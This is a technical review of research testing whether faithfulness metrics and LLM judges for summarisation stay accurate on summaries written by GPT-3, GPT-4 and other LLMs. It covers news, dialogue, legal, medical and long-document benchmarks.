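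Goyal and colleagues think the metrics were wrong to give GPT-3 low scores on CNN, because they "rarely found any factual errors" when they read its summaries. They base this on their own reading and don't report how many summaries they read or how many errors they found. They also call the metrics "completely ineffective" on GPT-3, which is hard to reconcile with the XSum results, where four of the five metrics ranked GPT-3 first, as readers of the BBC articles had.

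"News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3" judged each metric by whether it reproduced the readers' ranking, which on CNN articles was GPT-3, BRIO, T0. This is an odd test for a faithfulness metric, because readers ranked T0 last there mainly for its length and coverage, which a faithfulness metric ought to ignore.

### Human ratings of faithfulness

The preference study and the metric study used different articles, so neither could show that a metric had scored a particular set of summaries wrongly. Jain, Keshava and colleagues (2023) partly filled this gap in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning*. They had three annotators rate the consistency of each summary from 1 to 5 for 100 of the 500 CNN articles in the metric study. GPT-3 averaged 4.73, BRIO 4.65 and T0 4.47. DAE, QAFactEval and SummaC-Conv had also scored BRIO above T0, but they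 had scored GPT-3 below both. The 0.08 gap between GPT-3 and BRIO is too small to establish that GPT-3 was more faithful, but the ratings give no support to the idea that it was much less faithful.

Jain and colleagues also tried an LLM judge, a later version of GPT-3 that was given four scored examples before each summary. It ranked the three systems in the same order as the human raters, with average scores of 0.996, 0.993 and 0.981 out of 1. A judge that gives such high scores could rank the systems correctly and still miss most individual errors. It also came from the same model family as one of the systems it graded.

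*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* gives faithfulness ratings for more systems, on 100 articles each from CNN/DM and XSum. Three crowd workers voted yes or no on whether each summary was faithful, and the table shows the average share of yes votes. Davinci Instruct v2 is another name for text-davinci-002, and Curie and Ada are smaller models from the same series.

| | CNN/DM | XSum |
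|---|---|---|
| Davinci Instruct v2, zero-shot | 99% | 97% |
| Curie Instruct, zero-shot | 97% | 96% |
| Ada Instruct, zero-shot | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-3 175B without instruction training, zero-shot | 76% | 80% |
| Davinci Instruct v2, five examples | 98% | 77% |
| PEGASUS | 97% | 57% |
| BRIO | 94% | 58% |
| Journalists' reference summaries | 84% | 37% |

These ratings put errors below 5% for the two larger instruction-trained models, but not for all zero-shot models. The row with five examples uses the same model and articles as the zero-shot row, but adds five reference summaries to the prompt. On XSum, this cut the faithful share from 97% to 77%, so much of the unfaithfulness of XSum-trained systems probably comes from the summaries they learned to imitate.

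DAE and QAFactEval were right to rank GPT-3 above PEGASUS and BRIO on XSum, since people also found it far more faithful. On CNN/DM, people scored GPT-3 two points higher than PEGASUS, a difference that could easily be chance on 100 articles. DAE's average score on CNN was more than 15 points higher for PEGASUS than for GPT-3. The articles were again different, but a discrepancy this large is more likely to come from the metric.

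### Reference summaries and tuned components

Goyal and colleagues suggest two causes. The first concerns metrics that are trained models, such as FactCC and DAE. Training requires examples of faithful summaries, and developers can get these easily by assuming that a dataset's reference summaries are faithful. The metric may then learn to reward whatever those references have in common. Fine-tuned summarisers imitate the same references and GPT-3 doesn't, so GPT-3 would score lower for writing differently.

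This describes some versions of DAE. Goyal and Durrett built one of their training sets by having a program paraphrase reference summaries. The references counted as correct, and new information in the program's weaker paraphrases counted as an error. Goyal and Durrett trained another version on 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had marked the errors. That version did much better on XSum but reached only 55.9% balanced accuracy on CNN/DM. The GPT-3 study describes its DAE only as an updated version for document-level factuality, so it is unclear how far the first cause applies to it.

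Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built the original FactCC training data from single sentences in news articles, without using reference summaries. For faithful examples, they left the sentences unchanged or paraphrased them by translating them into another language and back. For unfaithful examples, they swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or added or removed a "not". They thought this adequate because summarisers of the time mostly paraphrased single sentences or short passages. As a result, every faithful example the classifier saw in training stayed close to one sentence of the source.

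The second cause is the way developers choose components for question-answering metrics. Fabbri and colleagues tried several options for each step of QAFactEval and kept the combination that worked best on SummaC's validation set. The best combination for those older summaries may not be the best for GPT-3's. This explanation is plausible, but badly matched components could raise GPT-3's score as easily as lower it, so it cannot explain on its own why QAFactEval ranked GPT-3 last on three datasets and first on the fourth.

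### Do the metrics reward copying?

Goyal and colleagues also noticed that systems with more abstractive summaries, which depart further from the article's wording, tended to get lower scores. In one of their examples, from a CNN article on mortgage rates, BRIO's summary copies the article's wording for the latest average rate on 30-year loans, 5.09%. GPT-3 wrote that rates had "fallen slightly in the past few weeks". Both are reasonable, but BRIO's version is much easier to match to a source sentence.

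*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) had already given evidence that metrics relied on such matches. It used SummEval's human ratings of 16 summarisers on CNN/DM and measured copying by density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. DAE's scores correlated at 0.76 with density and 0.38 with the human faithfulness ratings. For FactCC the figures were 0.59 and 0.36. Density alone correlated with the human ratings about as strongly as DAE did. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) found that systems that copy more tend to make fewer errors, which made copying a useful signal.

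DAE and FactCC did poorly at comparing systems that were both faithful and abstractive. When Durmus and colleagues compared all the systems in pairs, DAE picked the more faithful one 80% of the time and FactCC 79%. Among systems with a human rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30, both metrics fell to 38%, which is worse than chance. The researchers also trained a new metric to ignore density, and it reached 59% on the same group.

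GPT-3 probably belongs in that group. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, text-davinci-002's summaries of about 50 words had a density of 12.1, compared with 2.1 for freelance writers' summaries of the same articles. A metric that rewards copying should therefore score careful human writers even lower than GPT-3.

XSum looks like a good test of this explanation, because GPT-3 reused more of the article's wording than BRIO there, but less on CNN. In Goyal and colleagues' BBC summaries, 42% of GPT-3's two-word sequences were absent from the article, compared with 61% of BRIO's. On CNN the figures were 41% and 36%. If metrics reward copying, GPT-3 should score below BRIO on CNN and above it on XSum, and it did on DAE, QAFactEval and SummaC-Conv.

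But an accurate metric would also have ranked GPT-3 first on XSum, because the XSum-trained systems were less faithful. The reversal rules out a uniform bias against GPT-3's writing, but it does not show whether the metrics were detecting errors or copying. It also counts against the simplest form of the reference-summary explanation, since a metric that rewarded resemblance to XSum's references should have favoured BRIO and PEGASUS on that dataset. A metric that had learned from CNN/DM's references, which borrow heavily from the article, would reward copying on every dataset, and the reference-summary explanation would then be hard to distinguish from the copying explanation.

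T0's results fit the copying explanation less well. On CNN, 45% of T0's two-word sequences were new, slightly more than GPT-3's 41%, yet DAE scored T0 .756 and GPT-3 .667. On the BBC articles, T0 reworded more than BRIO, yet four of the five metrics scored T0 higher on XSum. Although the wording figures come from the 2022 articles and the scores from the older test sets, the share of new wording is unlikely to explain the scores fully.

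Long copied passages may matter more than the number of new words. T0's summary of the mortgage article is copied entirely from it. Length could also contribute, since a longer summary contains more that a metric can reject, and GPT-3's CNN summaries averaged about 68 words while T0's averaged about 40. GPT-3 also often opened with phrases such as "The article discusses", and a news article rarely contains support for a statement about itself. QAFactEval could turn that phrase into a question with no answer in the source and score it zero. Goyal and colleagues didn't check the metric scores for any of these effects, and separating them would take controlled edits to the same summary.

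### Why rare errors make metrics hard to validate

None of this tests whether a metric can pick out an unfaithful GPT-3 summary. Goyal and colleagues compared average scores for whole systems, so their result does not show that the fall in detection accuracy AggreFact found across earlier generations of summarisers continues with GPT-3. DAE could give GPT-3 a low average and still score its few unfaithful summaries below the rest, in which case only DAE's threshold would fail to transfer.

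Testing this requires labelled errors, and GPT-3 made few in its news summaries. At an error rate of 1%, annotators would have to label about 10,000 summaries to find 100 errors, compared with about 230 at PEGASUS's 43% error rate on XSum.

Labelling mistakes also distort benchmark results more when unfaithful summaries are rare. Suppose annotators catch every unfaithful summary but also mark 2% of faithful ones as unfaithful, and a perfect metric scores 1,000 summaries.

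| | 1% unfaithful | 43% unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 10 | 430 |
| Faithful summaries labelled unfaithful | 20 | 11 |
| Share of labelled errors that a perfect metric flags | 33% | 98% |
| Its measured balanced accuracy | 67% | 99% |

The metric is perfect in both columns, but its measured accuracy is 32 points lower on the more faithful system. A comparison between PEGASUS and GPT-3 could therefore appear to show a failure of transfer when the labels caused the entire difference. Some of the "no" votes on text-davinci-002's summaries (1% and 3%) may also be mistakes of this kind.

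These models were superseded long ago, and their error rates on short news articles are a poor guide to how current models handle other material. But the same arithmetic applies to any summariser that seldom makes mistakes. To collect enough errors, researchers have to use harder documents or weaker models, such as Ada Instruct, which received 12% "no" votes on CNN/DM and 19% on XSum. A benchmark of harder documents differs from the old ones in its sources as well as its summarisers, and one built on weaker models may contain errors that stronger models don't make.

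## Dialogue summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca compared with fine-tuned models

GPT-3 made so few errors in its news summaries that researchers could hardly test whether metrics detect them, but LLMs make more errors when they summarise everyday conversations. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton (2024) had GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B summarise dialogues for which other researchers had already labelled the summaries of fine-tuned systems. They ran the same metrics on both groups of summaries, which is close to a direct test of transfer because the source dialogues are the same.

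### Two sets of labels for the same dialogues

The dialogues come from SAMSum, which contains short written chats invented by linguists, and DialogSum, which contains spoken conversations. The labels for the fine-tuned systems come from two earlier projects. For *Reference Matters*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2023) took 500 dialogues from each collection and collected four summaries of each, from BART, UniLM and two systems designed for dialogue. College students judged all 4,000 summaries, marked the wrong words and wrote corrected versions. For *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built a smaller dataset, FacEval, from 150 SAMSum dialogues and four systems based on BART. Two annotators labelled each summary, and a third settled disagreements.

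Ramprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Alpaca, an instruction-trained version of LLaMA, only the dialogue and a one-line request for a summary. They then labelled errors in the summaries in two rounds. In the first, two freelance proofreaders marked the shortest passages that misrepresented the dialogue or added something it did not support. Their agreement, measured by the overlap between their marked passages, was 67%. In the second, one of the researchers, a linguist, sorted the marked errors into categories. The team applied the same categories to the errors that earlier annotators had marked in BART's summaries.

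| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical error | Wrong order of events, faulty reasoning, a wrong verb or negation | Jane asks to meet at 4:30 instead of 5, and the summary has her suggesting a later time |
| Referential error | A pronoun or statement linked to the wrong person | One speaker asks the other to call or email, and the summary swaps the two |
| Circumstantial inference | A plausible conclusion the dialogue never states | "Their son Johnny" |
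| World knowledge | A fact from outside the dialogue | A speaker says "Biden" and the summary says "Joe Biden" |
| Figurative misinterpretation | A joke or sarcasm taken literally | Alyssa mocks a singer's national anthem, and the summary says she likes it |
| Nonsensical text | Bad grammar, or repetition of the prompt | – |

### "Their son Johnny"

In the dialogue behind the third example, Greg calls Betsy "honey" and tells her he has to stay late at work. Betsy asks about Johnny. Greg wants her to pick him up, but she is working long hours too, and she reminds him that Tuesdays are his days "in the kindergarten". GPT-4's summary mentions "their son Johnny".

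The affectionate name, the shared pick-up duty and the kindergarten all suggest that Greg and Betsy are a couple with a young son. But the dialogue would also fit if Johnny were Betsy's son from an earlier marriage, or a grandson. "Their son" isn't an intrinsic error, since nothing in the dialogue contradicts it, but under a strict definition it is an extrinsic error because the dialogue never states it.

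Ramprasad and colleagues explain such gaps with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Greg and Betsy both know who Johnny is, so neither says it. The summary's reader doesn't know, and an LLM tends to infer the missing relationship. News articles are written for strangers and state more of these relationships, which may be one reason LLMs have less to infer when they summarise news.

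Inferences can be hard to distinguish from restatements. GPT-4 also wrote that Johnny "has to be picked up from kindergarten". Greg and Betsy never quite say that either, but Ramprasad and colleagues single out only "their son".

### Fewer distortions and more inferences

About 23% of GPT-4's dialogue summaries contained at least one inconsistency, compared with 40% for Alpaca, 35% for BART and between 42% and 47% for the other fine-tuned systems. GPT-3's rate on news was less than 5%. Alpaca roughly matched BART on DialogSum but did worse on SAMSum. Overall, Alpaca's rate was closer to BART's than to GPT-4's, so an average over the two LLMs describes neither model well.

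The BART figure is hard to reproduce from the original labels. Gao and colleagues found errors in 26.0% of BART's SAMSum summaries and 31.2% of its DialogSum summaries, and BART's error rate in FacEval was about 36%. The average, weighted by number of dialogues, is about 30%. Ramprasad and colleagues may have used only some of the dialogues, which could explain the difference. If BART's rate were 30%, GPT-4's lead would be 7 points instead of 12.

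The kinds of error differed more than the error rates did.

| | GPT-4 and Alpaca | BART |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstantial inferences, share of all errors | 38% | 1% |
| Logical errors, share of all errors | 17% | over 50% |
| Misattributions, share of referential errors | 58% | 5% |
| Coreference errors, share of referential errors | 42% | 95% |

A misattribution credits a statement or action to the wrong speaker, while a coreference error makes a pronoun or noun refer to the wrong person. Referential errors overall were about equally common in both groups.

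Ramprasad and colleagues cite AggreFact as evidence that error types shift between generations of summarisers, but AggreFact contains no LLM summaries, so their own labels are much better evidence that LLMs make different errors. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) found a similar shift using the same labelling scheme for fine-tuned BART and Flan-T5 models and seven LLMs. All the models summarised the same texts from nine domains, including 25 DialogSum dialogues. The commercial LLMs had a lower rate of intrinsic errors than the fine-tuned models on both dialogues and other documents.

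The 1% for BART is less reliable than the 38% for LLMs because it counts only passages that the earlier annotators had marked as errors. If a student thought "their son" was a fair reading and left it unmarked, the linguist could not have categorised it later. BART probably infers less, since it learned from SAMSum's reference summaries, which average about 23 words and leave little room for asides. GPT-4's summary of Greg and Betsy's conversation has about 40 words. But some of the difference may come from how strictly each group of annotators marked errors.

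### LLM judges lost accuracy

Ramprasad and colleagues tested four older metrics and three LLM judges. ChatGPT-DA gives a yes-or-no verdict on the whole summary. (In AggreFact, the same name referred to a judge that gave a score from 0 to 100.) The team designed the other two judges, ChatGPT-Span and ChatGPT-SpanMoE. ChatGPT-Span lists the unsupported passages in a summary, then rates the support for each from 1 to 5 and drops any that get a 5. If any passage remains, the summary counts as unfaithful. ChatGPT-SpanMoE works the same way but uses a separate prompt for each of five error types, leaving out nonsensical text. They ran each judge once without examples and once with four.

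The table gives balanced accuracy on whole summaries. For methods that mark passages, it also gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for finding the right passages.

| | Balanced accuracy, fine-tuned | Balanced accuracy, LLM | Passage F1, fine-tuned | Passage F1, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 47.5 | 49.5 | – | – |
| QAFactEval | 45.0 | 39.8 | 10.2 | 8.5 |
| SummaC-ZS | 43.3 | 49.7 | – | – |
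| SummaC-Conv | 51.2 | 46.9 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-DA, no examples | 73.0 | 60.3 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-DA, four examples | 72.1 | 61.6 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-Span, no examples | 73.5 | 63.9 | 23.6 | 30.6 |
| ChatGPT-Span, four examples | 72.2 | 64.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| ChatGPT-SpanMoE, no examples | 73.8 | 68.0 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| ChatGPT-SpanMoE, four examples | 75.6 | 70.3 | 29.0 | 33.2 |

Every LLM judge did worse on LLM summaries than on summaries from fine-tuned models. ChatGPT-DA without examples dropped by almost 13 points, and the best method by about 5. These judges use no tuned threshold, so a badly chosen one can't explain the drop. The broad ranking transferred, since all six versions of the LLM judges beat all four older metrics on both groups. But the gap between the best and worst judge was only 3.5 points on the fine-tuned models' summaries, compared with 10 on the LLM summaries.

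ChatGPT-SpanMoE's smaller drop in accuracy doesn't show that it transfers better in general, because the team developed its error types while studying these LLM summaries and then wrote a prompt for each type. With no examples in the prompts, using separate prompts raised ChatGPT-Span's accuracy by 0.3 points on summaries from fine-tuned models and by 4.1 points on LLM summaries, as one would expect from prompts written for LLM errors.

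Circumstantial inferences could account for most of ChatGPT-DA's loss. Suppose each unfaithful summary has one error, and ChatGPT-DA catches 70% of those with other kinds of error but accepts every circumstantial inference. Since 38% of the errors are circumstantial inferences, its catch rate falls to 0.62 × 70%, or 43%. The catch rate makes up half of balanced accuracy, so balanced accuracy falls by about 13 points, close to the observed loss. The 70% is a guess, and the real judge probably catches some inferences. But the example shows that a judge could be as good as before at finding distortions and still lose this much because it accepts inferences that the annotators count as errors.

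The judge may also make the same inferences as the summariser. The methods are named after ChatGPT, but Ramprasad and colleagues mention GPT-4 as the model behind them when they discuss the study's limitations. A model that infers from a dialogue that Johnny is the couple's son when it writes the summary could easily infer the same when it checks it. The published accuracies combine results for GPT-4's and Alpaca's summaries, so they can't show whether the judge was more likely to miss errors in GPT-4's.

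Lee and colleagues also found that an LLM judge was less reliable on LLM summaries. Their annotators saw a label from Claude 2.1 for every summary sentence and could overrule it. They overruled labels most often on summaries from commercial LLMs and least often on those from the fine-tuned models.

### The older metrics had almost no accuracy to lose

The four older metrics averaged 46.8% on the fine-tuned summaries and 46.5% on the LLM summaries. Their scores were already around chance on the fine-tuned summaries and had little room to fall, so the similar averages don't show that the metrics transfer. SummaC-ZS rose from 43.3% to 49.7%, but this only took it from below chance to chance.

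These metrics had done better on news. QAFactEval, for example, scored between 60% and 70% on the newest fine-tuned summaries in AggreFact. It therefore lost most of its accuracy in the move from news to dialogue, before any LLM was involved, probably because dialogues differ so much from articles. The support for one summary sentence may be spread over several turns, and the metric has to match "I" and "you" to the right people.

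Balanced accuracy well below 50% needs explaining, because random guessing would rarely produce it. A metric that guessed at random on 100 unfaithful and 200 faithful summaries would score within about 6 points of 50% in 19 trials out of 20. QAFactEval's 39.8% is outside that range, and the study's test set was probably larger, which would make the range narrower.

The thresholds may be responsible. Ramprasad and colleagues chose them on about 150 dialogue-summary pairs, separately for each metric, dataset and group of systems, but don't give the rule they used. They also write that scores above the threshold count as nonfactual. On all four metrics a higher score means a more faithful summary, so this rule would reverse every verdict. Reversing every verdict turns a balanced accuracy of *b* into 100 − *b*, because each share of correct verdicts becomes the share of wrong ones. The sentence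 may be a slip in the write-up, but if the code followed it, the correct figures would be:

| | Fine-tuned, as published | LLM, as published | Fine-tuned, if reversed | LLM, if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 47.5 | 49.5 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| QAFactEval | 45.0 | 39.8 | 55.0 | 60.2 |
| SummaC-ZS | 43.3 | 49.7 | 56.7 | 50.3 |
| SummaC-Conv | 51.2 | 46.9 | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On the reversed reading, QAFactEval would have improved on LLM summaries and SummaC-ZS would have lost the little accuracy it had. The direction of change for any single older metric is therefore unreliable. It is safer to conclude that the older metrics perform poorly on dialogue, because all four scored between 43% and 57% on the fine-tuned summaries on either reading.

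A test without thresholds gives a similar result. Gao and colleagues used metrics to score each faulty summary and its corrected version. On 793 pairs from SAMSum, QuestEval scored the correction higher 30% of the time and the faulty original higher 47% of the time, with ties in the rest. On 873 pairs from DialogSum, each version scored higher 34% of the time. DAE and FactCC gave both versions the same score more than 90% of the time. The test is demanding because the corrections change as few words as possible. But it covers only fine-tuned summaries, so LLMs can't be the cause of these metrics' weakness on dialogue.

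UniSumEval adds some evidence on newer metrics. Across all nine summarisers' DialogSum summaries, the correlation with human faithfulness scores was 0.68 for G-Eval (a GPT-4 judge), 0.33 for AlignScore, 0.22 for both QAFactEval and MiniCheck, and −0.11 for SummaC-Conv.

### Passage scores moved the other way

All four versions of the passage-marking judges were better at finding the exact words that are wrong in LLM summaries than in those from fine-tuned models, though this task seems harder than judging a whole summary. The best version's F1 rose from 29.0 to 33.2.

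Ramprasad and colleagues attribute the higher scores on LLM summaries to ChatGPT-SpanMoE's success with circumstantial inferences. That can't be the main reason, because the largest gain, 7 points, went to ChatGPT-Span without examples, whose prompt doesn't mention such inferences. A difference in labelling is at least as likely an explanation. Annotators of the LLM summaries were told to mark "minimal spans", and ChatGPT-SpanMoE is also prompted for minimal passages, whereas the students who labelled the fine-tuned models' summaries marked words and phrases under different instructions. FacEval has no marked passages, so the fine-tuned side of this comparison excludes it, although the balanced accuracies include it.

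The two measures also count different things. A judge that finds four errors in one summary and misses the only error in each of three others finds more than half the errors but catches only one unfaithful summary in four. In any case, even the best method found only 31% of the marked material in LLM summaries, and only 36% of what it flagged was correct.

### Different annotators and different instructions

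Different people labelled the study's two groups of summaries, under different instructions, so a change in labelling strictness would look the same as a change in the judges' accuracy. The study also did not apply thresholds from one group to the other, so it can't show whether an old threshold would still work. It did not adjust for length either, although Ramprasad and colleagues describe the LLM summaries as often longer and more intricate.

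Two LLMs are also a small sample. Alpaca was a modest model even in 2023, and GPT-4 is long outdated. But errors were common in summaries by both the LLMs and the fine-tuned models, so a few mistaken labels would distort the results much less than they would for GPT-3's news summaries.

A comparison with UniSumEval shows how much labelling can matter. Its annotators found no factual error in 99.0% of the sentences that GPT-4-turbo wrote about short dialogues. Even if each summary had five sentences and every faulty sentence were in a different summary, only about 5% of the summaries would contain an error, far below the 23% that Ramprasad and colleagues found for GPT-4. The model version, the prompt and half of the dialogues were different, but Lee and colleagues deliberately selected texts that seemed to provoke errors, which should have raised the rate. Their annotators saw Claude's label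 and its reason before deciding, so if Claude accepted a plausible inference, they may have accepted it too.

### Should a reasonable inference count as an error?

By the usual definition, a detail the model infers should count as an error, because the source doesn't support it. Readers of the summary can't tell which details the speakers gave and which the model inferred. These inferences can also be wrong. In another of the study's examples, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron answers "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The LLM's summary calls Peyton "their daughter". In Greg and Betsy's chat, "honey" suggested a couple, but here the model took it to suggest a parent and child. Either reading of Peyton and Cameron's relationship is possible, and because linguists invented the SAMSum chats, there is often no fact to check the inference against.

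There is also a good case for allowing such inferences, because people who summarise a conversation for an outsider routinely fill in what the speakers took for granted, and a summary without them could be harder to follow. Ramprasad and colleagues consider them potentially reasonable in casual conversation, but contrast this with a medical summary that infers diabetes from a discussion of blood sugar, where a wrong guess could do real harm.

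The proofreaders' instructions don't settle whether "their son" is an error. New information counted as an error only if it was "neither common knowledge nor a logical inference" and relied on external facts or deductions. The phrase could be accepted as a logical inference or rejected as a deduction, and another pair of proofreaders might have judged it differently. Some later datasets have a separate label for borderline statements.

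*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar allowance for summaries that report what a speaker said as fact, calling them acceptable when little is at stake but a problem in, say, a bank's record of a call with a client. This is one of the categories it used to label 192 summaries that Llama-3.3-70B wrote of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Another category covers explanations that the summariser adds, such as that someone asked for a steak recipe "probably because they were hungry". These are close to circumstantial inferences, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did fairly well as judges when told to look for them, each with a balanced accuracy of about 73%. On changes of meaning, they scored only 55% and 52%. So inferences need not be especially hard to detect when the prompt asks for them. However, *DIAL-SUMMER* tested no fine-tuned summariser,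 so its results can't show a loss in transfer.

Whether circumstantial inferences count as errors affects the comparison between summarisers as well as the accuracy of the judges. Alpaca's error rate was 5 points higher than BART's. If these inferences were the only fault in more than about an eighth of Alpaca's unfaithful summaries, accepting them would put Alpaca ahead. Researchers who treat the labels as a fixed yes or no adopt the original decision about these inferences. Ramprasad and Wallace have already included the labels, under the name LLM-Dialogue, in the data on which they tested newer metrics.

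## Legal, medical and long documents

The dialogue results suggest that a change of subject matter can look like a failure to transfer. Many benchmarks of LLM summaries also use longer documents than the old news benchmarks, so a fair test has to separate the effects of subject and length from the effect of the summariser.

### The same summarisers on three subjects

In *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024) had the same two models, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, summarise 50 news articles from XSum and CNN/DM, 50 US legal bills and 50 medical papers from PubMed, which gave 100 summaries per subject. Two linguists judged the news summaries, two attorneys the legal ones and two doctors the medical ones. They marked every summary sentence that the source did not support.

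The first five rows of the table give rank correlations with the experts' labels. The agreement figures are Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| | News | Legal bills | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| QuestEval | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Share of three-word sequences copied from the source | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
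| Unsupported sentences per summary | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Experts' agreement on summaries | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Experts' agreement on sentences | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Sentences per source document | 26 | 78 | 80 |

The news column is evidence of partial transfer, because metrics developed on summaries from fine-tuned systems still put these newer summaries in a useful order. QuestEval's 0.45 is close to the 0.42 that its developers reported on SummEval, although the two tests used different kinds of label.

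Flan-T5 complicates this, because it may not have been a zero-shot summariser on news. Ramprasad and colleagues don't say whether its instruction training included XSum or CNN/DM, but T0, a similar model, was trained on both. *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) also classes Flan-T5-XL as a non-LLM. Flan-T5 made more errors than GPT-3.5, and the correlations combine the two models' summaries, so part of a metric's correlation could come simply from scoring Flan-T5's summaries lower. The study doesn't report separate figures for GPT-3.5, which would be better evidence.

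The lower correlations on bills and medical papers don't show that the metrics failed on legal and medical language. PubMed had about 16 unsupported sentences in 100 summaries, and the doctors seldom agreed on which ones they were. Noisy labels limit how well any metric can do. If two annotators' labels correlate at *k* and their mistakes are independent, even a perfect metric should correlate with the average of their labels at only

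√(2*k* / (1 + *k*))

If we use the sentence-level kappas as rough values of *k*, the ceiling is 0.89 for news, 0.54 for bills and 0.45 for PubMed. The best metric reached about two-thirds of the ceiling on news and a little over half on bills, so disagreement between the attorneys could explain most of the fall from news to bills. If we use the summary-level kappas, the ceiling for bills is 0.73, and disagreement explains much less of the fall.

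On all three subjects, the share of three-word sequences copied from the source (the copying row) correlated better with the experts' labels than any of the four metrics did. This share is a simple count that involves no training, so a lack of training on legal or medical writing can't explain why its correlation also fell, from 0.61 to 0.38 and then 0.16. Some of the fall must therefore come from the summaries or the labels.

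The types of error also differed. News summaries had more extrinsic errors, while errors in the specialised subjects were more often misreadings of the source. Ramprasad and colleagues suspect that the models have more background knowledge of the news and so add more of it to their summaries. When they asked the models to write an overview from a title alone, the overviews of news articles overlapped most with the originals.

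### Near chance without an LLM

The study of three subjects had no clearly fine-tuned summariser for comparison. In DiverSumm, by contrast, every summary of a government report, arXiv paper or chemistry paper came from a fine-tuned system. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) assembled DiverSumm in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* from 563 summaries that earlier teams had labelled, which also cover meetings and groups of news articles.

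They also introduced INFUSE, an entailment metric. For each summary sentence, it adds source sentences one at a time, best match first, and stops when another sentence no longer reduces the entailment model's uncertainty. The table compares the AUC of INFUSE and the two SummaC metrics, and its news columns use AggreFact.

| AUC, % | XSum | CNN/DM | Government reports | arXiv papers | Chemistry papers |
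|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 67.8 | 72.1 | 65.3 | 61.2 | 53.1 |
| SummaC-ZS | 70.3 | 74.5 | 79.4 | 69.4 | 54.4 |
| INFUSE | 73.4 | 76.2 | 80.5 | 71.4 | 54.1 |
| Average source length, tokens | 361 | 519 | 2,008 | 4,407 | 4,612 |

All three metrics were close to chance on the chemistry papers, whose summaries came from the fine-tuned models LongT5 and PRIMERA. Length doesn't explain the low scores, because the arXiv papers are nearly as long and INFUSE scored 17 points higher on them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DiverSumm's lower scores come partly from more powerful summarisers, but that can't be the reason for the chemistry scores. Anyone who compared CNN/DM with LLM summaries of chemistry papers would see a similar fall in scores and might attribute it to the LLM.

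The subject of a document also affects how stable a metric's scores are. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite summaries of science fiction stories, European human rights judgments and computer science papers without changing their meaning. AlignScore fell sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased or shortened the legal summaries, but was steadier on the stories. MiniCheck's scores barely changed, except when GPT-4o used logically equivalent negations. These tests have no human labels, so they measure stability rather than accuracy, but they suggest that a threshold chosen on stories would be unsafe for legal judgments. *LLM-ReSum* (2026), a comparison of 14 metrics on seven datasets, likewise concludes that factual consistency metrics work on news but do not generalise to specialised subjects.

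### A ranking that reverses

Zhong and Litman ran the largest comparison on long documents. They used the government reports and arXiv papers from DiverSumm, the bills and PubMed papers from the three-subject study, and two further datasets:

- LongEval, in which freelancers judged BART, LongT5 and similar systems' summaries clause by clause. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, found that this made annotators much more consistent than rating whole summaries. On science fiction stories, the spread of their scores fell from 18.5 points to 6.8 on a 100-point scale.
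- The long-document part of UniSumEval, with summaries by nine systems from BART to GPT-4-turbo.

They tested eleven evaluation systems. Three are trained metrics: INFUSE, AlignScore and MiniCheck-FT5. Four are LLM-based: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, FineSurE (which prompts an LLM for the type of error in each sentence) and Bespoke-MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained in much the same way as MiniCheck. The remaining four adjust MiniCheck's or Bespoke-MiniCheck's scores according to the structure of the text.

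The sharpest contrast is between DiverSumm, whose summaries all come from BART and PEGASUS, and UniSumEval, where seven of the nine systems are LLMs.

| AUC, % | DiverSumm | UniSumEval |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 88.1 | 57.3 |
| INFUSE | 87.2 | 52.9 |
| AlignScore | 84.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemini | 83.1 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 69.7 |
| FineSurE | 81.4 | 69.2 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 61.9 | 69.6 |

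The three trained metrics lost 27 to 34 points and dropped from the top of this table to the bottom. Bespoke-MiniCheck, which was last on DiverSumm, gained almost 8 points. Across all eleven systems, the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.67, so systems that did well on summaries from fine-tuned models tended to do badly on the mostly LLM-written ones.

This looks like the strongest evidence so far that metric rankings fail to transfer, but the two datasets differ in many ways besides the summariser.

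| | DiverSumm | UniSumEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 293 | 980 |
| Sources | Government reports, arXiv papers | Government reports, PubMed papers, science fiction, interviews, meetings |
| Average summary length, words | 391 (reports), 150 (arXiv) | 89 to 165 |
| Unsupported sentences | 10% | 7% |
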